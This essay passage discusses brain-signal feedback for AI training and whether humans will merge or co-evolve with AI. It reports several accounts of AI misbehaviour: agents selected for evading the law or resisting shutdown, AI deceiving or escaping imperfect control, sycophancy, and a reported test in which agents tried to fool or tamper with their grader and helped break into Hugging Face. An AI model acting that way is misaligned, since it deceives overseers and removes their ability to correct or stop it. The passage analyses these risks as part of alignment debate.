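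The second is hard to achieve. A rater who earned $15 an hour and conveyed 10 bits per second, Zheng and Meister's estimate for human behavior, would provide 2,400 bits per dollar. The fastest fMRI result in the roadmap's survey is about 7 bits per second. If the scanner costs another $500 an hour, that comes to about 50 bits per dollar. Implanted electrodes can reach 10 bits per second, but they require brain surgery, which hardly anyone would have just to rate chatbots.

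Brain recordings are also noisy, so Mineault and colleagues recommend studying a few people for at least ten hours each, and ideally hundreds of hours. One project recorded people watching six seasons of the sitcom *Friends*, about 50 hours in all. For safety research, Mineault and colleagues would prefer to have people play games that involve cooperation and ethical choices, such as Diplomacy, in which players form alliances and often betray them.

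#### A robot arm and a picture generator

Two experiments since the roadmap have used brain signals as feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a can and put it down elsewhere without hitting the objects around it. The feedback came from error-related potentials, involuntary EEG responses that occur when a person notices a mistake. The arm received a higher reward when the EEG decoder estimated a lower probability of error.

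Late in training, the arm succeeded 39% of the time with brain feedback and 54% of the time with detailed rewards that engineers had designed by hand. It never succeeded when it was rewarded only for finishing the task and penalized for collisions. The decoder was right only about 70 to 90% of the time for most people, so an AI can apparently learn from an unreliable signal.

However, Kim replayed earlier EEG recordings from 12 people who had watched a real robot behave unexpectedly. Nobody watched the simulated arm, so it could not have learned how those people wanted it to move.

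In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), ten healthy volunteers wore EEG caps while they judged whether AI-generated pictures were satisfactory. The best decoder predicted their judgments with 81% accuracy from brain activity recorded before they pressed a button.

Zhang and colleagues then used the decoder to control a picture generator. When the decoder detected dissatisfaction, another AI model critiqued the picture and rewrote the instructions, and the generator made a new picture. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the generator, the share of satisfactory pictures rose from 65% to 92%. One request, for seven ice cubes and three coins, took several attempts to get right.

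The study compared its results only with the first picture, so some of the improvement may have come from giving the AI more attempts and a critic. Zhang and colleagues counter that quality rose steadily from one round to the next, but that might also have happened if the critic had revised every picture. The brain signals only determined when the generator should try again and didn't change the generator itself.

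This system could help people who can't speak or press a button, the users Zhang and colleagues have in mind. For anyone else, a button would be more accurate. The system also reveals little about hesitation or unspoken disapproval, because the decoder learned from people's stated verdicts. The researchers asked for each verdict twice and discarded every trial in which the two differed, which removed the cases where people were unsure and a brain signal might have added most to a rating.

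Donoso cites this experiment as possible early evidence for training on brain signals. But choosing better pictures falls far short of making a capable agent honest or willing to accept correction. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) also warns that AI designed to model emotions could be used to manipulate people. An AI that learned which answers make people trust it could use them to gain trust it didn't deserve.

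### Whether the effort would do more elsewhere

In January 2023, 16 researchers and other specialists met for two hours to consider how neurotechnology might help with alignment. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* describes the six approaches they compared:

- using BCIs to extract human knowledge
- enhancing people
- studying how people form values
- "cyborgism", which mixes human and AI thinking
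- whole brain emulation, which means running a working copy of a brain on a computer
- using BCIs to provide a reward signal

The participants ranked these approaches by impact, feasibility and speed. They tended to consider the highest-impact approaches the slowest and least feasible. Cyborgism was an exception, since they thought it would be slow and difficult but not have an especially large effect. The organizers quickly ranked the approaches by cost themselves, because nobody chose to join the group for that.

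A two-hour discussion is weak evidence, but the pattern is a problem if AI is advancing quickly. One of the organizers, Lisa Thiergart, cut her estimate of the time until dangerous AI from ten years to five (2028), according to Foresight Institute's *Alignment Perspectives @ WBE Workshop 2023*.

niplav's objection is that even if BCIs would help, other work might help more. Some donors compare every charity with GiveDirectly, which simply gives cash to poor people. niplav suggests judging alignment projects in the same way against interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Interpretability is useful in many scenarios and can absorb a lot more work. niplav doubts that BCIs pass this test, though collecting the arguments raised niplav's estimate of their value by about half.

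A comment on *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* replies that the two fields mostly don't compete for the same money or expertise. An electrode specialist would probably not otherwise be studying language models, and medical investors pay for implants because patients need them. This is a good reason not to discourage work on BCIs, but it is less helpful to a donor who has to choose between the two with a fixed budget for AI safety.

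Some of this research could also speed up dangerous AI. *a case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that researchers would have to emulate parts of a brain before they could emulate a whole one, and that AI developers could use those partial emulations to build more capable systems. Donoso's proposals raise a similar concern because they include using brain data to improve AI's reasoning as well as its alignment.

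EEG caps already exist, so researchers could test the basic idea without waiting for better implants. One commenter on the workshop suggested comparing body signals with feedback from another AI model and thought that even a smartwatch that measured sweating might be enough.

A useful experiment would record people's brain signals as they rated AI answers, then have them rate the answers again after a week to check the facts. If the signals predicted the second ratings better than the first ratings did, recording brain signals would be worth the money. Otherwise, it would be better to spend the money on asking people twice.

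## The claim that humans will evolve with AI

Many advocates of merging see it as the next stage of human evolution, not just a way for brain interfaces to provide better feedback for training AI. In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball says that the fusion of people and technology began long ago, perhaps before writing, and has sped up over time. On this view, people need not fear that AI will displace them, because they will evolve with it.

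The claim doesn't require a merged being to have one will. Humanity as a whole might change alongside AI, and live on through it, even if premise 4 were false. But the claim is much easier to believe in some senses of "evolve" than in others.

### Genes, culture and redesign

In biology, evolution is change in the inherited traits of a population. It happens by natural selection when individuals differ, children resemble their parents, and some variants leave more descendants than others. Suppose people with a certain gene variant have 5% more surviving children than everyone else. In a simple model, the variant takes about 190 generations to go from 1% of the population to 99%. At 25 to 30 years per generation, that is roughly 5,000 years.

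Culture can speed up human evolution. In *How human evolution has been speeding up*, the anthropologist John Hawks describes evidence of hundreds of advantageous gene variants from the last 40,000 years, when change was about ten times faster than over the longer human past. Farming, for example, brought new foods and diseases, so different genes became useful. But even this faster evolution takes many lifetimes.

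In a looser sense, people evolve when they learn new ways of living from one another. Reading and smartphones spread this way, without any genetic change. People can also change themselves deliberately, by editing genes or implanting devices. Implants would spread more like reading than like genes, because children are born without their parents' implants.

| What changes | How the change spreads | Typical time |
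|---|---|---|
| Human genes | Some people have more surviving children | Thousands of years |
| Human culture | People copy and teach one another | Years to decades |
| Human bodies, by design | People choose a device or a genetic change | As fast as engineers, regulators and customers allow |
| AI models | Companies train and release new versions | Months |

A company that released a new model every four months would release 75 to 90 of them in one human generation. Genetic evolution can't keep up with that, so humans could evolve with AI only through culture or redesign.

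### What transhumanists have meant

Transhumanists have mostly used "evolve" to mean redesign. The biologist Julian Huxley, who did more than anyone to popularize the term "transhumanism", defined it in *New Bottles for New Wine* (1957) as "man remaining man, but transcending himself". In the same book, he compared humanity to someone suddenly appointed managing director of evolution, who never asked for the job and can't refuse it. Huxley was also a prominent eugenicist who wanted society to influence who had children. He described humanity as a whole as the director, but in practice some people would be making decisions about others.

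In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec argued instead that human culture will become able to evolve without people. Culture still depends on human bodies, he wrote, but machines do more of the work of maintaining it every year. Once they can repair, reproduce and improve themselves, he expected human DNA to be "out of a job". This is succession, the replacement of humans as the main agents on Earth by AI or by beings derived from humans. Moravec thought of the machines as humanity's children and was fairly cheerful about it.

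Ray Kurzweil predicts that humans will merge with their technology. As *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity* explains, his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) divides the history of the universe into six epochs, beginning with physics and chemistry and ending with intelligence spreading through the cosmos. He places the merger in the fifth. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil still forecast human-level AI by 2029. He expected microscopic robots to begin linking the brain's outer layers to computers in the 2030s, and human intelligence to have grown enormously by 2045.

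In 2026 Kurzweil became a product and vision adviser to Subsense, a Californian start-up that wants to build a brain interface that doesn't require surgery. Users would inhale nanoparticles through the nose, and magnetic coils in a headset would use the particles to read from or stimulate neurons. "Ultimately, we want to merge the smartphone with the brain," he said at a company event, according to International Business Times' *AI Pioneer Ray Kurzweil Joins Startup Building Brain Interface*. Subsense has raised $27 million and is still testing parts of the technology, including in mice. The headset at the event was a non-working mock-up. The company hopes to begin human trials as soon as 2027.

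*Quantum Leaps* calls Kurzweil's dates obsolete because scientists are still far from being able to simulate a human brain. That criticism now looks weak for AI, which has advanced quickly without anyone simulating a brain, and his 2029 date for human-level AI looks reasonable. His forecast for the merger looks much less likely because brain interfaces take so long to test and approve. Human-level AI could therefore arrive before humans are able to merge with it.

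Huxley, Kurzweil and Altman all have deliberate change in mind. Altman wrote that we will be the first species to "design our own descendants". Unlike natural selection, implants depend on people deciding to design, sell and accept them, so it is misleading to call the change evolution, which makes it sound like something that will happen to everyone anyway.

### The argument from earlier tools

People who claim that humans will evolve with AI usually argue that humans have always changed with their tools, and that AI is the next such tool. They conclude that humans will change with AI instead of being displaced by it, and that whatever humans become will be a continuation of humanity.

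Humans have changed with their tools, sometimes genetically. For example, many adults can digest milk because their ancestors kept cattle.

It is less clear that AI belongs in the same series. Earlier tools, such as the plow and the printing press, always needed people to operate them, so humanity as a whole stayed in charge even when new machines displaced workers such as handloom weavers. AI agents can already operate other tools, and AI is doing a growing share of designing its successors. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) points out that people will still control this process at first, because they decide which systems get computing power. But nothing guarantees that they will keep deciding this, and Moravec predicted that they wouldn't.

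Ball suggests a reason AI might keep needing people. Much human knowledge is tacit, like a carpenter's sense of how hard to press on a chisel, and nobody has written it down. A close link to the brain might let AI use this knowledge, which would make AI and people more capable together than apart. That is a good reason for AI companies to want such links now, but less of a reason to expect the partnership to last, because an AI that had learned what the carpenter knows would need the carpenter less.

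### Dogs, horses and mitochondria

Even if humans and AI change together, they may not both benefit. Co-evolution only means that each of two populations affects how the other changes. Flowers and bees co-evolve, but so do parasites and their hosts. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives the example of the lancet liver fluke, which needs to get inside a grazing animal to reproduce. It makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat both the ant and the fluke.

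Dogs are probably the most encouraging example of co-evolution with a more powerful species. They descend from wolves that began living near people at least 15,000 years ago. Hundreds of millions of dogs are alive today, compared with perhaps a few hundred thousand wolves. Most pet dogs are well fed, and many people love them. But people also decide which dogs may breed, and have bred some, such as pugs, to have faces so flat that the dogs struggle to breathe.

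Horses worked with people for thousands of years. People bred them for strength and speed, and designed harnesses, roads and armies around them, but tractors still replaced most of them. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and only about 3 million by 1960. Farmers switched because tractors were cheaper, not because horses had become worse at their work or people had come to dislike them. The horses that remain are mostly for leisure, and many of them live better than plow horses did because people enjoy keeping them.

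In 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that man will become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* quotes this prediction. Butler thought machines would depend on people and therefore treat them kindly, but that dependence could end, as farmers' dependence on horses did.

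Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, are the most extreme case. They descend from a free-living bacterium that began living inside another microbe around two billion years ago. The two became so dependent on each other that neither could survive alone. Mitochondria are now in nearly every cell of every animal and plant, so in one sense they have been very successful. But a human mitochondrion has 37 genes, while a free-living bacterium typically has thousands. The cell's nucleus, which descends mainly from the other microbe, controls almost everything else.

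### Humans and AI as one evolutionary individual

In a 2025 PNAS paper, the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg proposed that humans and AI could similarly become a single "evolutionary individual". Such a unit reproduces and passes on its traits as a whole, so natural selection acts on the whole. A human body is such a unit. Its cells divide, but nearly all of them die with the body, and only eggs and sperm can contribute to the next generation.

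In a passage reproduced by Bownds (2025), Rainey and Hochberg describe an AI spread throughout society that advises people and mediates between them. The AI learns from humanity and gradually shapes it, even if the AI can't copy itself. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), Rainey and Hochberg see early signs of this in AI's influence on whom people date and which jobs they get, and in people's reliance on AI for memory and decisions. In time, people might provide energy and reproduction while AI handled information.

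This would be a kind of merger, though not the one Musk hopes for. Nobody would need an implant, and the combined being would be something like a society with its AI rather than one person with an AI extension.

#### How the pair could reproduce

Humans and AI could depend on each other without becoming one evolutionary individual. Becoming one would require something that ties their reproduction together. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* notes that people in modern societies depend on one another more than ever, but that this doesn't make societies into units that reproduce.

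*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) suggests a simple way that humans and AI could evolve together. Each child would receive an AI device with algorithms copied from the parents' devices. If some families raised more children because their AI gave better advice, their genes and algorithms would both become more common, and selection would act on the pair. Over many generations, humans and AI could each lose abilities that the other supplied.

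This is logically possible, but the difference in speed makes it an implausible forecast. Ten generations of such families would take 250 to 300 years, while an AI given to a newborn would be obsolete before the child could read, so most parents would surely replace it with the latest model.

Rainey's newer version, in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), avoids this problem by considering companies. Companies compete and differ, but they don't normally reproduce. If a company stored its routines, knowledge and training methods in an AI system, it could copy that system to a new site, hire new people and produce a similar second company. Competition would then favor the combinations of business and AI that copied themselves most reliably. Rainey expects that such companies would tend to choose and keep employees who complied with the AI's routines. That could happen in years instead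 of centuries, without any genetic change.

#### Who would be in charge

Hochberg says that a transition of this kind would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since many of the great transitions in the history of life involved a loss of autonomy and led to more complex and stable forms. This is true, but stability benefits the whole, and people might reasonably care more about what happens to the parts. For example, a liver cell is part of a successful organism, but the organism will destroy it if it divides at the wrong time.

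Rainey is blunter in the 2026 paper, where he argues that nothing guarantees the lineage that begins a transition will end up in charge. Humans could become like mitochondria, essential but subordinate, and the fact that they had created AI "would confer no protection". He gives transmissible cancers as an example of something that comes from within a lineage and then harms it. One such cancer, a facial tumor that Tasmanian devils spread by biting each other, began as the cells of a single animal and has since killed a large part of the species.

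Becoming one evolutionary individual would not give humans and AI one mind. A cell and its mitochondria are one individual, for instance, but they don't think. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) treats having one mind as a separate question and asks what further organization a human-AI combination would need to count as a single thinker.

Rainey and Hochberg don't think any of this is settled. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) says they want researchers to study past transitions so that people can steer this one and keep their agency.

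### Whether natural selection would favor AI

Hendrycks thinks AI is more likely to displace people than to join with them. Natural selection can happen outside biology, wherever there is variation, some resemblance between one generation and the next, and differences in how successfully the variants spread. AI systems meet all three conditions, because companies build many different ones, base new models on old ones, and copy whatever sells.

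He worries about the traits this process would favor. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and a competitor tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has all the first one's options plus some illegal ones, so it will sometimes make more money. Other companies will then copy it. Agents that are hard to switch off will also tend to outlast those that are easy to switch off. Hendrycks calls such traits selfish, but he doesn't mean that the AI has selfish feelings. Similarly, lions that kill other males' cubs aren't wicked, and the behavior spreads because it lets them father more cubs.

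AI could also evolve much faster than people. Hendrycks imagines AI that rewrites itself so quickly that millions of generations fit into a human lifetime. He doubts that AI would keep people around for the sake of variety. Groups often make better decisions than individuals, but adding far less capable members, as people might be compared with AI, would not improve those decisions.

#### Breeding AI like dogs

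The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, but they don't think it follows that AI will become selfish, because that depends on who does the selecting. Wolves had to survive in the wild, while dogs had to please people. In *Will humanity be subjugated by superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry suggests that we might shape AI as we shaped dogs, by choosing helpful and unaggressive systems. Fierce competition wouldn't necessarily prevent this, since dog breeders also compete and their customers still want dogs that don't bite.

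*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and says that we shouldn't worry about AI wanting to enslave or exterminate us. Since people select AI for being useful, the paper predicts that it will be submissive and sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear. The danger would then be that it confirms people's false beliefs and makes them more extreme.

Dogs are a weak source of reassurance about AI because breeders mostly selected them for traits that left people in control, such as coat, size and temperament. AI companies select for intelligence, which a system would need to deceive people or escape from them. The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels make this point in a 2026 PNAS paper, which HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* summarizes. They add that imperfect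 control favors whatever gets around it, as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria. An AI wouldn't need to be very clever to do this, since even the rabies virus, which has no brain, can change a dog's behavior.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because both think a great deal depends on people keeping control of how AI reproduces. Boudry and Friederich agree that superintelligent AI would be very dangerous if it "went feral", reproducing without human supervision. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry notes that Müller and his colleagues similarly distinguish AI that people breed from AI that evolves in the open, though he thinks the second is further away than they do.

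#### When dependence makes AI helpful

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a mathematical model to test Butler's hope that machines will be kind to us because they need us. In the model, helpful AI spends some of its resources on people, so it reproduces more slowly than selfish AI, which spends everything on itself. Selfish AI also benefits if helpful AI makes people richer, so dependence on people is not enough to favor helpfulness.

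Helpful AI can still outcompete selfish AI if disasters happen and people choose which systems to rescue. AI systems that share the same software or data centers can all fail together. In a simplified example with invented numbers, selfish AI triples every year and helpful AI only doubles. After four years, a shared failure leaves 1% of the copies of systems that nobody restores and half the copies of those that people do.

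| Type of AI, starting at size 1 | After four years | Share that survives the failure | Final size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, and people restore it | 16 | 50% | 8 |
| Selfish, and nobody restores it | 81 | 1% | 0.81 |
| Selfish, and people restore it by mistake | 81 | 50% | 40.5 |
| Selfish, and it restores itself | 81 | 50% | 40.5 |

Helpful AI ends up about ten times larger than selfish AI if people can tell the two apart and selfish AI can't repair itself. If either condition fails, selfish AI ends up about five times larger.

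Lo and Zhao expect both conditions to become harder to meet. AI will probably get better at maintaining itself. There may also be too many AI systems for people to restore more than a small share of them. Checking which systems deserve help takes work, but everyone benefits from the result, so each person would rather leave it to someone else.

Punishing selfish AI is not a simple solution either. In the model, weak penalties don't discourage selfishness, and very strong ones can give AI more to gain from looking helpful or evading the inspectors. Lo and Zhao mention a test at OpenAI in 2026 in which about 1,200 AI agents spent much of their effort trying to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them. Around 700 of them helped break into the AI platform Hugging Face.

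Even an AI population that remained partly helpful might not be helpful enough for humans to survive. But in this model, AI that couldn't restore itself at all could never wipe people out, because it would decline along with them. The model contains no data about real AI and reduces AI behavior to two types, so its results describe what could happen and are not forecasts.

An advocate of merging could use the model to defend AI that can't run without a living human partner, since this design would keep the dependence that protects people. But anyone could gain an advantage by building AI without that restriction, just as farmers gained one by buying tractors. People would have to ban AI that can run without a human partner, and their safety would then depend mostly on the law.

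### Whether descendants unlike us would be a loss

The last step in the argument is that if humans change along with AI until their descendants are mostly or entirely machines, those descendants would be a continuation of humanity. Some people think this outcome would be good, or at least nothing to regret.

According to Hendrycks, Google co-founder Larry Page has called digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber has said that humans won't remain "the crown of creation" and that this is fine, because they are a small part of a grander process leading toward greater complexity.

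The better arguments for welcoming succession don't rely on a cosmic process. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten asks whether someone who would care about the future of an adopted child would also care about a child they had built from electronic parts, and had designed much more thoroughly than parents design anyone. People who would care only about the adopted child need to explain the difference, since neither child has their genes. Parents also don't usually consider it a tragedy if their children outlive them and turn out cleverer. If our successors were happy, curious and kind to one another, it might be mere prejudice to mind that they weren't made of flesh.

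That is a serious argument, but it supports caring about such beings more than letting them replace us. Adopting a child doesn't normally require the parents to die. Another reader points out that we would be appalled by someone who wanted to replace all Chinese people with robots, and asks why replacing everyone would be better. The argument also assumes that the successors would be conscious, and Schneider's worry that AI may feel nothing applies to them too.

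Hendrycks objects that Page and the others confuse evolution with progress. Evolution gave humans an appetite for sugar that makes many of them ill, and a tendency to distrust strangers. It could also harm the machines by trapping them in endless arms races with one another. He argues that even someone who wanted machines to fill the universe would have little reason to hurry, since a fatal mistake could lose everything, while a delay might lose only a few galaxies a year.

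#### Agar's case against radical enhancement

The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks people have good reason not to radically enhance themselves, even if the result would be impressive. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he defines radical enhancement as improving important abilities far beyond what is possible for humans now. He doesn't object to moderate improvements. He argues that some experiences are valuable to us because of the kind of beings we are, and that a radically enhanced being might no longer value them.

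A woman who has trained for a year to run a marathon in under four hours cares about the race because it is hard for a human body, and her friends admire her because they know roughly how hard it is. If she could run it in ten minutes without getting tired, she would lose most of what made it worth doing. Much the same might be true of learning the piano, or of a friendship between two people who need each other's help.

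One objection is that people already go through changes like this. A seven-year-old who loves hide-and-seek might be horrified to learn that she will one day prefer talking about mortgages. Yet adults rarely wish they had stayed seven, because growing up brought them things a child can't appreciate. Radically enhanced people might look back on us in the same way. But almost everyone grows up, and children can ask their parents what it is like. There are no radically enhanced people to ask yet, and those who dislike the change may be unable to reverse it.

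Agar's argument is about what people today have reason to choose. It doesn't imply that enhanced beings would live bad lives, since they could rightly value things that mean nothing to us. But it raises doubt about whether "continuation" is the right word. Huxley wanted man to remain man, and a being that no longer cared about anything humans care about would not obviously be human.

#### Whether merger would be extinction

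The philosopher Émile Torres argues that merging with AI would itself be a form of human extinction. Torres uses the term "pro-extinctionist" for the view that some kind of posthuman should replace humanity. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* applies the term to Altman. It argues that if people became digital minds, they would belong to the same species as the AI, and *Homo sapiens* would be gone. On that argument, our species would end whether AI killed us or we merged with it, which are the two options Altman offers.

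The article argues persuasively that most people wouldn't choose to become digital, and that the owners of the technology would have little reason to offer it to everyone. A merger that saved only a few thousand billionaires and their friends would not save humanity as a whole.

It is less fair to Altman, whose idea of merging includes close friendship with a chatbot. In 2016 he told The New Yorker that uploading his brain would be the "full-on-crazy version" of the merge, though he added that he'd love it. The phrase suggests he also had milder versions in mind, which wouldn't end the species.

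The word "extinction" also covers different kinds of events. A species can disappear because all its members die childless, or because its descendants gradually change until biologists give them a new name, which is called pseudoextinction. If all humans freely chose small changes over thousands of years, and each generation was glad of them, our species might disappear in this second way without anyone being killed. People could still regret it, as they regret the loss of a language even when its last speakers' grandchildren are alive. But it would not be a catastrophe like a war that killed everyone, and using the same word for both without saying which is meant would be misleading.

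The milder kind is acceptable because it is slow and people choose it. A merger meant to keep up with AI may not meet either condition. It would have to happen within decades, and people who felt they had to merge or be left behind would not be choosing very freely.

### How many people would accept an implant

In a November 2021 Pew Research Center survey of more than 10,000 American adults, 78% said they would not want a computer chip implanted in their brain to let them process information much faster and more accurately, while 20% said they definitely or probably would. Widespread use of the chips seemed a good idea for society to 13% and a bad idea to 56%. Respondents were much more favorable to implants that would help paralyzed people move.

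In a similar Pew survey in 2016, about a third of Americans said they would want a chip to improve their thinking. The questions were not identical, so the difference may not mean that people had become more wary. The 2021 survey also predates ChatGPT and Neuralink's first human implant, and opinions may have shifted since. People who see colleagues get ahead with an implant may answer differently from people who are asked to imagine one.

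Some of the resistance seems to be about the method. About six in ten said an implant would be more acceptable if people could switch its effects on and off, and about half said it would be if it didn't require surgery. This is encouraging for companies like Subsense and Merge Labs. It also suggests that many people would want to be able to stop, which a deep merger would make difficult.

If these attitudes lasted, humans wouldn't evolve with AI as one species. Perhaps a fifth would take the implants. The rest would live alongside both AI and the people who had merged with it, and would need some protection other than merging.
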